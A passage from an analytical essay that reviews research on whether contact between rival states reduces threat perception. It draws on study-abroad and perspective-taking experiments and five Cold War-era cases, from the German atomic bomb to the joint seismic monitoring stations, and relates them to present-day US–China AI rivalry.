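The average effect hardly shrank under those rules, and Lowe calls the two averages nearly identical. The reviews disagree about race and ethnicity. Pettigrew and Tropp found similar patterns whether or not the contact was with a racial or ethnic group, but in the 27 experiments, contact aimed at ethnic or racial prejudice worked substantially less well than contact aimed at other prejudices.

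The stricter rules may explain part of this. Random assignment stops people who are already well disposed from choosing contact, which probably matters most where ethnicity affects who mixes with whom. A delay gives the good mood after a pleasant session time to wear off. This could also explain why the newer average is weaker than the −0.33 from the earlier experiments, if Lowe is comparing it with Pettigrew and Tropp's overall figure. But the 27 studies cover several kinds of prejudice, with only a few studies of each, so some of the gap could be chance.

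A more basic problem for rival states is that prejudice against a people differs from fear of their government. An American engineer could like every Chinese colleague she has met and still believe that Beijing intends to use AI to overpower her country. To learn whether contact affects worst-case assumptions, researchers have to ask people how threatening they find the other government as well as how much they like its citizens.

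### What a semester abroad changes

Jones did ask about both in *Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community* (2014), using a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than the researcher divide people into comparable groups. Many American undergraduates spend either the autumn or the spring semester abroad. In the winter break of 2008–09, Jones surveyed 571 of them from eleven colleges, of whom 286 had just returned and 285 were about to leave.

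Everyone in the sample had chosen to go abroad, so a difference between the groups would not simply reflect the outlook of people who like to travel. Both groups answered at the same time, so the same news had reached them. They were similar in income, politics and earlier travel. The returning group had more final-year students, and some colleges sent more students abroad in one semester than the other, so Jones adjusted for class year and college.

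The table shows the two groups' average answers and the estimated effect of studying abroad after all of Jones's adjustments. An effect about twice its standard error or larger is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Scale | About to leave | Just back | Adjusted effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards host culture | 1–100 | 82.3 | 81.5 | −0.02 (1.36) |
| Trustworthiness of host people | 1–7 | 5.16 | 5.15 | +0.02 (0.11) |
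| Threat if host became an economic superpower | 1–7 | 3.22 | 2.84 | −0.25 (0.17) |
| Threat if host had the more advanced military | 1–7 | 3.62 | 3.25 | −0.29 (0.17) |
| Threat if host built the next generation of nuclear weapons | 1–7 | 4.26 | 3.63 | −0.61 (0.18) |
| Warmth towards American culture | 1–100 | 72.4 | 77.5 | +4.93 (1.92) |
| Nationalism | Seven-item score | 4.72 | 5.73 | +0.91 (0.44) |
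| Belief in American superiority | Five-item score | −2.35 | −2.20 | +0.42 (0.32) |

The students came home no fonder of their hosts. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a change of more than about three points in either direction, although students who started at 82 out of 100 had little room to rise. They also thought they shared fewer values with their hosts than departing students expected to. They did trust their hosts more in one small respect, as they were somewhat more willing to ask a stranger in a café to watch their laptop.

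The students nevertheless felt less threatened. The drop was clearest on the nuclear question, at about a third of a standard deviation. The drops for economic and military power were smaller, and after all adjustments neither is clearly distinguishable from chance. The students also grew prouder of the United States, but no more convinced that it was superior to other countries.

Jones calls this combination "enlightened nationalism" and suggests that the students had learned to see real differences as unthreatening. Jones also raises the possibility that they had simply become more confident that the United States would remain the leading power. If so, the result would be little help with China, which worries many Americans because it is strong. Perceived threat fell further among students who had been to developed countries than among those who had been to poorer ones. This fits poorly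 with the second explanation, since a visitor should find it harder to feel superior in a developed country. But developed countries may also have looked more threatening to begin with, and Jones draws no conclusion from the difference.

Jones also cites a history of the contact hypothesis by Dana Bramel, who argues that the idea took shape after the Second World War among psychologists trying to show that hatreds such as anti-Semitism had no basis in fact. On that view, contact works by correcting a mistaken belief. According to Bramel, even Allport accepted that it could work this way only where the groups had no real grounds for enmity. Two governments that compete over chips and military power do have such grounds. Contact might correct what each has exaggerated, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the rest of their hostility, and it would be worrying for security if it did.

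The study's main weakness as evidence about contact with a rival is that the most popular destinations, Spain, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, are all NATO allies of the United States. Too few students went to any one country to support reliable conclusions about it, so the study cannot isolate the effect of a semester in China. The survey also overlapped with Barack Obama's inauguration, which might have lifted national pride, though Jones found no rise around that date. Students were surveyed within weeks of their return, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts.

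### When contact goes badly

Contact with a rival can include discrimination. *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule* (Fan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with several hundred Chinese first-year undergraduates at American universities. Students who read xenophobic comments about Chinese people expressed more support for China's authoritarian government than those who did not. The researchers concluded that discrimination makes it harder for exchange programmes to pass on democratic values.

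However, the students did not think any worse of the American political system, so an exchange programme that only asked its students what they thought of the United States would have missed the damage. In a summary for Good Authority, the researchers attribute the effect mainly to anger at the comments, which they think pushes away students who would otherwise have been likely to favour democratic values.

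Both these students and Jones's felt more attached to their own country after contact, and neither group changed its opinion of the host country much. But Jones's students mostly seem to have come to appreciate home from a distance, while the Chinese students were reacting to an insult. A rise in national loyalty after contact is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also measure perceived threat.

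The experiment varied the comments that students read, and reading a hostile comment is much milder than being refused a visa or interrogated at an airport. Its results support a claim about the quality of contact. Because it did not compare students who went to the United States with similar ones who stayed in China, it can't show whether those students would have been more or less hostile had they never left home.

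### Imagining the rival's point of view

A government with few visitors to learn from could still ask its own officials to picture a situation as the rival sees it. Psychologists call this perspective-taking, and it is a common prescription for the security dilemma.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran matching survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). They found in both countries the pattern of thinking that the security dilemma requires, and it was stronger among Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed which policies they preferred, but often moved them towards escalation.

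According to *Effort versus accuracy*, the same action by a rival could lead one respondent in the Landau-Wells (2024) experiment to escalate and another to back down, depending on what they already believed about the rival. This makes sense if people rely on their existing beliefs when they imagine the rival. Someone who thinks Chinese leaders are frightened would imagine frightened leaders and want to calm them, while someone who thinks they are waiting for an opening would imagine that more vividly than before.

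*Perspective-taking* can also work for some people in a country and not others. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans about a hypothetical treaty, after telling a random subset to consider how another country's leader would see it. They varied the subject (climate change or nuclear proliferation) and the country (China or India). The exercise increased support for cooperation, but only among respondents with particular partisan leanings, according to Landau-Wells.

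Other attempts to talk people out of the security dilemma have done no better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that theorists expect to ease mutual fear:

- whether one can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones
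- economic interdependence
- nuclear weapons
- the fact that the fear runs in both directions

None of these prompts readily lowered perceived threat. The experiment does not quite test Jervis's theory, although the result seems to count against it because the first prompt is one of his conditions for cooperation. Survey respondents were only reminded of that condition, and the weapons themselves did not change.

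### Effort and accuracy

Perspective-taking can correct a misjudgement only if people imagine the other side correctly. Researchers seldom check this, because they have no way to verify what a foreign leader fears. Landau-Wells instead studied fears that people could report themselves. In a survey experiment with 839 Americans, half rated how dangerous they found either climate change or illegal immigration, on nine kinds of harm such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half guessed the answers of people who were worried about the issue.

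Landau-Wells mapped the range of answers that the worried respondents gave and counted a guess as accurate if it fell inside that range. Worried people do not all give the same answers, so a single average would have been a poor standard. She then generated 500 sets of random answers to see how often they would count as accurate.

On average, people guessed better than chance, but only because of those who themselves thought the issue was dangerous. The others' guesses fell within the correct range less often than random answers did. Their wrong guesses were closer than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but misunderstood the people they were describing. Sharing the worried group's concern mattered more than sharing its party or ideology, and thinking about the group's emotions first did not help.

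The participants were Americans guessing about other Americans, with no deception and nothing at stake. Officials judging a foreign rival have a harder task. If the result carries over, an American official who considers loss of control a fantasy will probably misjudge why a Chinese counterpart raises it, and may mistake a sincere concern for a bargaining tactic. Engineers who worry about the same failures might understand each other better, which would be a reason to include them in talks, but no experiment described here has tested this on engineers.

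Abbe (2026), a monograph for American security practitioners that reviews behavioural research on the United States and China, likewise warns that perspective-taking carries risks. It urges policymakers to avoid "mirror imaging", or assuming that the other side reasons as they do. An American official told to take China's perspective may make this mistake and describe what an American would do in China's position.

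People also misjudge the views of their own compatriots. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, compares seven pairs of surveys covering 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought that the public was more isolationist than it was, even though they live among these people and can read their opinion polls. They have much less information about what the Chinese public, or a closed circle of Chinese leaders, is thinking.

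### From survey respondents to officials

Almost all of these findings come from students or ordinary citizens, but trained officials may not respond very differently on the whole. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), also by Kertzer, pools 162 comparisons in which researchers tested the same treatment on political elites and the public. It concludes that political scientists overstate the gap in how the two groups make decisions.

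*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports an experiment with decision-makers from Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Costly signals affected how resolved the leaders thought an adversary was, much as they did for the public. These signals included sunk costs, which the sender bears whatever happens next. How credible a leader found a signal depended on the leader's general outlook on foreign policy, not on military or political experience. In Patell and Guest's game, by contrast, a sunk cost cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. The experiment concerned shows of resolve, which are meant to worry the receiver, while the game concerns shows of restraint, which are meant to calm it. But people who are impressed by sunk costs as a sign of resolve may also be impressed by them as a sign of restraint, where they are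 weaker evidence.

The setting officials work in probably matters more than their training. A survey respondent answers alone, usually without much hurry, and no one at the office finds out what she said.

Officials deliberate in groups, and groups seem harder to reassure. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues compared how individuals and small groups judged an adversary's resolve. Groups began with a higher estimate and revised it less in response to new information. In the worked example, this would be like starting with a higher prior and giving less weight to the scientists' report, although a committee might treat hostility differently from resolve. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022) reported three earlier group experiments on errors such as reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made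 it. Groups made these errors as much as individuals did, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones.

Officials may also have to decide quickly. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, combines a time-pressure experiment with surveys, Cold War texts and a study of Ronald Reagan. It finds that people favour retaliation and standing firm when they judge quickly and intuitively, and lean towards diplomacy when they think more slowly. A call on the planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing could therefore help by giving officials another hour to think, even if they don't fully believe what they hear.

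Real cases come with far more detail than survey questions do. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Kertzer and several co-authors varied the amount of detail and found that extra context weakened the effects of their treatments. A prompt that shifts opinion in a three-sentence story about China may therefore have little effect on an official who is also weighing briefings, reports and old grievances.

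Career concerns are a further complication. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 American foreign policy professionals, mostly at think tanks, and interviewed 55. About 22% of those surveyed said they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, usually more confrontational ones. Many feared that their views on China, or their ties and experience there, would make them look naive or compromised.

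In an experiment within the survey, half of the respondents had to enter their names at the start, and the other half stayed anonymous. If pressure was distorting what people said, the named half should have sounded more hawkish, but overall it did not. The expected difference appeared only among respondents who reported having felt pressure. That finding is weaker than it looks, because the question about pressure came at the end of the survey, and being named could have affected who admitted to feeling it. Cerny and Truex had also preregistered a broader prediction and turned to this group as the project developed. The interviews give the finding some support, since many participants described speaking differently in public and in private.

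The sample also covers a small part of the field. Cerny and Truex emailed 7,841 people, and 6.3% took part. People who had felt pressure may have been more eager to reply or more afraid to. Only 15 respondents worked for the government at the time, though 43% had done so at some point.

Even so, the lessons of contact can get lost at home, according to the interviews. The usual behaviour was what Cerny and Truex call "discourse mirroring", putting a recommendation in the prevailing language of threat so that people will listen to it, rather than outright lying. An expert might return from Beijing less worried than when she left but still write a memo that sounds as worried as everyone else's.

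What advisers say appears to affect decisions. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict as hawks came to dominate the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own inclinations. The records can't show how many of those hawks were merely trying to sound like the others.

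## Historical cases of contact and misjudgement between rivals

Governments have had to act on their judgements of rivals, with consequences that volunteers in an experiment don't face. Historians can sometimes find out later whether those judgements were right. For each of the five cases below, it helps to know how much contact the two sides had, what they believed, what was true, and what corrected the mistake, if anything did.

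### The German atomic bomb

In the 1930s nuclear physicists trained in one another's laboratories and read the same journals. The Second World War cut most of those links. Physicists in Britain and the United States could no longer find out what their German colleagues were working on, but they knew how good those colleagues were. The Nuclear Museum, an American museum of atomic history, connects the lasting Allied fear of a German bomb with Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate working for the Nazis.

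That fear was out of date for much of the war. By the end of 1942, according to the museum, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built anything like the Manhattan Project, the huge American-led effort to make a bomb. Leaders of the Manhattan Project did not know this. They knew from earlier contact with German physicists how talented the Germans were, but that contact gave them no information about German decisions. As a result, they were probably more afraid than they would have been of strangers.

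General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe with the advancing armies. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-American physicist. According to HistoryNet, the committee that interviewed him in autumn 1943 said he would gather evidence on German science in general. A major then took him aside and told him that he would really be investigating the atomic bomb.

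In Strasbourg in November 1944, the Alsos Mission captured papers that Goudsmit later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research (quoted in U.S. Army, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). The mission later captured most of the key German scientists and thousands of research documents (Nuclear Museum, *Alsos Mission*, 2014). Goudsmit thought it had succeeded only because it arrived before anyone could remove the evidence or tamper with it. An invading army made that possible, so rivals at peace can't use the same method.

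The Allies' decision to race in 1942 seems reasonable, even though it rested on a mistaken belief. As in the earlier worked example, being caught out would have been far worse for them than a false alarm. But the news from Strasbourg did not stop the project. The United States tested its first bomb eight months later, when it still had a war against Japan to finish and an enormous programme close to success.

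The Alsos team was also already treating an ally, the Soviet Union, as a rival. Soon after the fighting ended, the team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it and took an appreciable part of the world's radium, and nobody told the Soviets.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the first two Sputnik satellites went up that autumn. American analysts responded with a special estimate judging that Soviet missile testing had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash programme. The CIA (1975) treats this judgement as the beginning of the "missile gap" controversy over whether the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles.

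The American and Soviet governments were in regular contact through embassies in each other's capitals, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev toured the United States in 1959. But Soviet leaders had good reason to misrepresent their strength, and American diplomats could not visit the missile sites to count the missiles. The CIA considers "an information gap of major proportions" central to the dispute.

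In 1960, analysts tried to improve their estimates of Soviet ICBMs by re-examining all the evidence they had, as they explain in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, which the State Department has since published. The big change came only in September 1961, when *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* reported that new information had caused a "sharp downward revision", to between 10 and 25 launchers.

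Even the corrected figure was too high. According to a later estimate in the same State Department series, analysts had concluded by 1963 that the Soviets had deployed their first-generation missile, the SS-6, at only four launchers in a single complex.

The head of Air Force intelligence had rejected the 1961 revision. Another printing of the document, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), shows that he considered about 50 launchers likely. One of his four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial missile force. But a government with few missiles may act aggressively to hide the fact. Like Landau-Wells's survey respondents, he relied on what he already believed about the rival. The Air Force also had an interest in the answer, since it was building its own missiles.

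The CIA credits agents, intercepted communications and photographs with together settling the missile gap question in late 1961, although satellites usually get the credit. None of the three kinds of intelligence depended on Soviet goodwill. Missile launchers suit this kind of checking because they are large and stationary.

The Soviets eventually built a large force. By October 1963, American analysts believed that 105 to 120 ICBM launchers were operational, so the alarmists were partly right to expect a buildup, though they had the date wrong. Construction of all the missile complexes that analysts had identified by then began before December 1961. Under the spiral model, American building would have encouraged some of this, but the number of launchers does not show why the Soviets built them.

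### RYaN and Able Archer 83

Relations between Washington and Moscow were bad in the early 1980s, but the two governments still talked. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes two conversations with the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov. In November 1982, Andropov complained to Vice President George H. W. Bush that their countries had squandered almost all the stability between them. In June 1983, he warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that miscalculation could lead to war.

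While Andropov ran the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, it started a project to detect a Western surprise attack. The project was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet and allied agents were to watch for signs of preparation, such as unusually full car parks at the White House, officials leaving dinners abruptly, big blood drives, museums closing to move their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. The KGB and its partners did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986.

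A list like that produces false alarms. Suppose each of the 292 indicators had a 1% chance of appearing on a given day for some innocent reason, and that the indicators were independent. The chance of at least one false sign that day would be $1 - 0.99^{292}$, or about 95%. KGB stations abroad also had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Moscow could therefore have received a steady supply of warnings that their senders did not believe.

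In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not take part, to signal that it was only a rehearsal. However, some of the procedures were new, and American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in other years. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them, and grounded most other aircraft from 4 to 10 November. These details come from a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the review in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, after their organisation,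 the National Security Archive, spent 12 years trying to have it declassified.

On 5 November Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert. If the order applied to all of them, at least 108 armed aircraft were ready to take off within 30 minutes. His commander asked whether to raise the American alert in response. Perroots said the evidence did not justify it. A month later he saw an intercept report on another Soviet air force, the 4th Air Army, whose alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Editorial Note*, a State Department history of the episode, reprints the memo he wrote on retiring in 1989. He wrote that if he had known all this at the time, "I am uncertain what advice I would have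 given."

Perroots's memo is evidence that more information does not always make rivals safer. The 1990 board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Had he known more about what Soviet aircraft were doing but no more about why, he might have recommended an American alert, which Soviet officers could have taken as proof that the attack was coming.

#### What American analysts made of it

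American intelligence agencies did not believe the Soviets were afraid. In December 1983 CIA analysts wrote that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war, according to the National Security Archive. In May 1984 the agencies jointly concluded that Soviet leaders perceived no genuine danger of imminent conflict. When the British ambassador brought his government's concerns to the State Department, some Americans suspected the British only wanted Reagan to tone down his rhetoric and delay new missiles in Europe.

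They had reason for doubt, because NATO was about to deploy those missiles, the Soviet Union was campaigning hard against them, and talk of impending war helped the campaign. The Soviet government would have said it feared an attack whether or not it did. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later recalled that the president thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that Americans could not let bother them, or faking it, which was all the more reason to pay no attention.

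The board that reviewed the episode in 1990 read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried by Able Archer" and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". It also accused the analysts of assuming that, because Americans knew they would not start a war, Soviet leaders must know it too, which is the "mirror imaging" Abbe warns about. The board conceded that it relied partly on information nobody had in 1984, above all from Gordievsky, who fled to Britain in 1985.

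#### The case against a war scare

Miles thinks the board got it wrong. Its witnesses were American and British, but he went to the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and found much less alarm in the files. East German officers knew the outline of the Able Archer exercise before it began and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise is barely a page long. East Germany's best spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war.

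On this account, RYaN could hardly have caused a panic in 1983 because it did not yet work. It belonged to a KGB research institute that was trying to use computers to analyse intelligence. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that fundamental decisions about the project had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered RYaN a waste of time.

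Senior Soviet leaders did not act as if they expected an attack. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, met on 15 November and discussed domestic business. It had held an emergency meeting in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Also in September, a new warning system indicated a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty dismissed it as a false alarm, and the General Staff promptly agreed.

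Miles also traces most of the popular story back to Gordievsky, whose recollections passed from one book to the next until they looked like independent evidence. Gordievsky described an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found the telegram in an archive.

These arguments make it very hard to believe that Soviet leaders were about to strike first, but they are less conclusive about the armed forces. Miles points out that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear use, when Soviet forces would have been unlikely to relax if anyone feared a trick. But the 1990 board reported that most Soviet aircraft were grounded until the 10th. Miles's evidence comes mainly from allied archives and interviews, since the KGB's archives remain closed, and retired officers may be reluctant to admit that they were frightened.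 State Department historians, who had both kinds of evidence to consider, say in the National Security Archive's document that the reason for the Soviet reaction "remains unclear".

Soviet leaders probably did fear the future military balance. Miles finds Warsaw Pact officials preoccupied with the possibility that new American missiles, combined with missile defence, would eventually leave them unable to retaliate. By January 1984, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, had reached a similar view. He wrote that Soviet leaders were very nervous about the military balance in five to ten years but not especially nervous about an immediate clash. Patell and Guest's model is about this kind of fear.

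Historians also disagree about what Reagan learned. A week after the exercise he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. In June 1984 he read a CIA memo on Soviet preparations and called the events "really scary". Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that he understood the danger. McFarlane denied that the scare changed policy, and said Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second.

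### Soviet biological weapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons. It then ran a secret offensive programme for nearly two decades. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities, plus nearly 50 institutes and production sites that worked under civilian cover. The cover included the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

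A Soviet weapons scientist could present himself to foreigners as an ordinary academic. The West learned the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from two defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, left in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013).

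In *Biohazard*, a memoir written with Stephen Handelman, Alibek says that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. One defector's memory is weak evidence of what thousands of scientists believed, and the belief would have comforted anyone who was breaking the treaty. Still, his account is plausible, because people inside a secret programme know how easily a state can hide one and may find it hard to imagine that the other side has not done the same.

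Western governments did not publicise what Pasechnik told them. *Planning a Plague* reports that they needed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, for negotiations on German reunification and conventional forces, and feared weakening him. It also quotes an unnamed American official complaining that the Soviets were lying at the highest level. Western governments' many other dealings with Moscow made the subject harder to raise.

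According to the same account, a team of American and British experts visited four Soviet facilities by invitation in early 1991. The Soviets continued the cover-up, but the visitors saw telling evidence such as aerosol chambers. Like the rival in the worked example, the Soviets tried to stage a reassuring visit, but their guests left more suspicious.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on stronger terms, which allowed visits with unlimited access, sampling and staff interviews as long as the visitors respected confidential information, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). A Russian general told reporters that his side also had "some questions" for the British and Americans. From the mid-1990s the United States also ran cooperative projects with former weapons centres across the old Soviet Union, as the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation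 of Biological Weapons* describes.

Russia still refused access to four military sites, according to Scientific American's *Soviet Bioweapons Still a Threat*, which quotes the researcher Kathleen Vogel as saying, "We have no proof, but there are concerns". Contact had grown enormously at the civilian institutes, whose staff welcomed visits and were often short of money, but it could not answer questions about the sites that stayed closed. A military with nothing to hide might also have refused access, but Russia had lied about biological weapons for twenty years, and outsiders were no longer inclined to give it the benefit of the doubt.

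### Pugwash and the seismic stations

Scientists from East and West had been meeting privately at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. In 1986 two groups of scientists went further and set up instruments together.

They wanted to influence an argument about nuclear testing. American and Soviet leaders had agreed in the 1970s to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, and each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they produced. A typical formula is

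$$m = a + 0.75 \log_{10} Y,$$

where $m$ is the magnitude on distant seismometers, $Y$ is the yield in kilotons, and $a$ depends on the local rock. Some rock carries waves much better than others. Suppose, for illustration, that American analysts used a value of $a$ from their own test site in Nevada, and the true value at the Soviet site was 0.3 higher. They would then overestimate every yield by a factor of $10^{0.3/0.75}$, or about 2.5. A permitted test of 150 kilotons would look like one of roughly 375, and honest analysts would accuse the Soviets of cheating.

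Fixing an error like this requires measuring how waves travel near the test site. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project was meant to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a test ban and to collect data that would improve estimates of yields. American physicists gave Thomas Cochran an award for negotiating the agreement, and his lecture appeared as *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987).

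Within three months, American seismologists had equipment running at stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, which they staffed jointly with Soviet scientists. In September 1987 the teams set off three large chemical explosions there to test the stations' sensitivity and study how well the ground carried high-frequency waves. The stations were among the developments that most improved American measurement of Soviet tests. Because other seismologists could check the results, governments could use them without trusting the environmentalists, the Academy or each other.

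The Academy that hosted these stations also gave cover to biological weapons work, though presumably most of its members didn't know about it. The Academy was open about seismology, so a foreign scientist who judged it by the seismic project would have wrongly concluded that it was open about all its work.

The argument in Washington continued despite better data. Between 1982 and 1990, American and Soviet officials renegotiated the rules for verifying nuclear tests. Van der Vink and Paine credit those negotiations with new procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance. They also describe how opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainties in seismic monitoring and presented them as a fatal flaw. The United States kept testing, partly because many officials wanted to continue regardless of whether they could detect cheating.

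#### Evangelista and the reply

The American political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the broadest claim for networks like these in *Unarmed Forces*. Using Russian archives and interviews, he traces Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to the early Yeltsin years. He concludes that transnational groups sometimes played a crucial role by encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones. They could do so because outside information and ideas were scarce in the closed Soviet society. Writing about the seismic stations in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), the Russian writers Amramina and Pilipenko go further, arguing that non-governmental organisations can achieve things politicians cannot.

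The publisher of Evangelista's book acknowledges that many observers think these groups had negligible influence and that the Reagan administration deserves sole credit for ending the Cold War. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, dismisses the credit given to Reagan's hard line as "conservative mythology". Neither extreme helps much here. A more serious objection to crediting the scientists is that Soviet leaders listened to them when it suited them.

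The seismic project gives that objection some support, because it helped to win support for a policy Gorbachev had already adopted. He had announced a halt to Soviet testing in 1985 and wanted the Americans to join. A Soviet scientist told reporters that the authorities had approved the stations to convince sceptics that a ban could be verified, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported that the two teams announced plans for a Soviet visit to Nevada just after meeting Gorbachev.

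Even a leader who wants to prove that he is not testing needs a way to do it. The Los Angeles Times called the Soviet permission unprecedented, and Soviet officials probably would not have invited American seismometers to the edge of their main test site if scientists had not brought them a workable plan. The network seems to have given Gorbachev a more convincing way to pursue a test ban, though it probably did not persuade him to want one. That is close to Evangelista's claim that outsiders supplied information and ideas. The seismic stations do not support his stronger claim, that outsiders changed what Soviet leaders wanted, because that would require cases in which a leader adopted a policy he had previously opposed.

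### The cases side by side

| Case | Contact at the time | What people believed | What was true | What corrected the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–45 | War had cut links between physicists | Germany might build a bomb first | By the end of 1942 Germany thought a bomb unlikely to succeed | Captured papers, November 1944 |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Embassies and a leader's visit, with no access to missile sites | The Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in ICBMs | It had four SS-6 launchers in the field | Agents, intercepts and photographs |
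| RYaN and Able Archer, 1983 | Occasional high-level meetings amid deep suspicion | Some Soviet officers may have feared an attack; American analysts thought the fear was propaganda | NATO planned no attack; the extent of Soviet fear is disputed | A double agent's reports, then archives, and only in part |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972–92 | A treaty and civilian science, with site visits from 1991 | The West did not know the programme's full scale; by Alibek's account, Soviet scientists thought the Americans were cheating | The Soviet programme was huge; the American one had ended | Two defectors; visits left doubts about military sites |
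| Seismic stations, 1986–90 | Private scientists working together near the test site | Opponents said that nobody could verify a test ban | Seismic monitoring was better than they claimed | Shared measurements and official negotiations |

Conversation alone did not correct a mistaken belief about a rival's weapons in any of these cases. People changed their minds because of documents, photographs, defectors or instruments. Friendly contact led to the correction only in the seismic project, where it gave scientists access to something they could measure.

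It also mattered who controlled what the visitors saw. In 1991, Soviet officials invited the experts to four sites but kept hiding the programme. At Semipalatinsk, American scientists brought their own instruments and stayed to run them. A test of a rival's AI model would raise the same issue, because a visiting team learns much more by choosing the questions than by watching a demonstration.

Americans overestimated German physics and Soviet missiles, but for years they knew too little about Soviet germ weapons. If officials had been less suspicious, they would have judged the missiles more accurately, but they would have been even less aware of the germ weapons.

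### What five cases cannot prove

These five cases are famous because something went wrong or nearly did. Historians seldom write about rivals who had little contact but judged each other correctly, since nothing much happened. The cases therefore cannot show how often having little contact leads to error. Estimating that would require a list of rival pairs chosen without regard to how things turned out.

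The cases also cannot isolate the effect of contact. Physicists lost touch in 1939 because war had started, and the war would have made the Allies fear Germany even if the physicists had kept writing to each other. The seismic project took place under a Soviet leader who wanted better relations, which could account for both the contact and the improved understanding. Relations were much worse in 1983, under a different leader, so the project is weak evidence of what private scientists could have achieved during Able Archer.

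Four of the five cases are also between the United States and the Soviet Union. All four involve Soviet secrecy, American technology and the memory of Germany's surprise attack in 1941, so they are closer to one long case than to four independent ones. China today is far more open to foreign business and travel than the Soviet Union ever was. None of the five cases had an equivalent of today's private AI developers.

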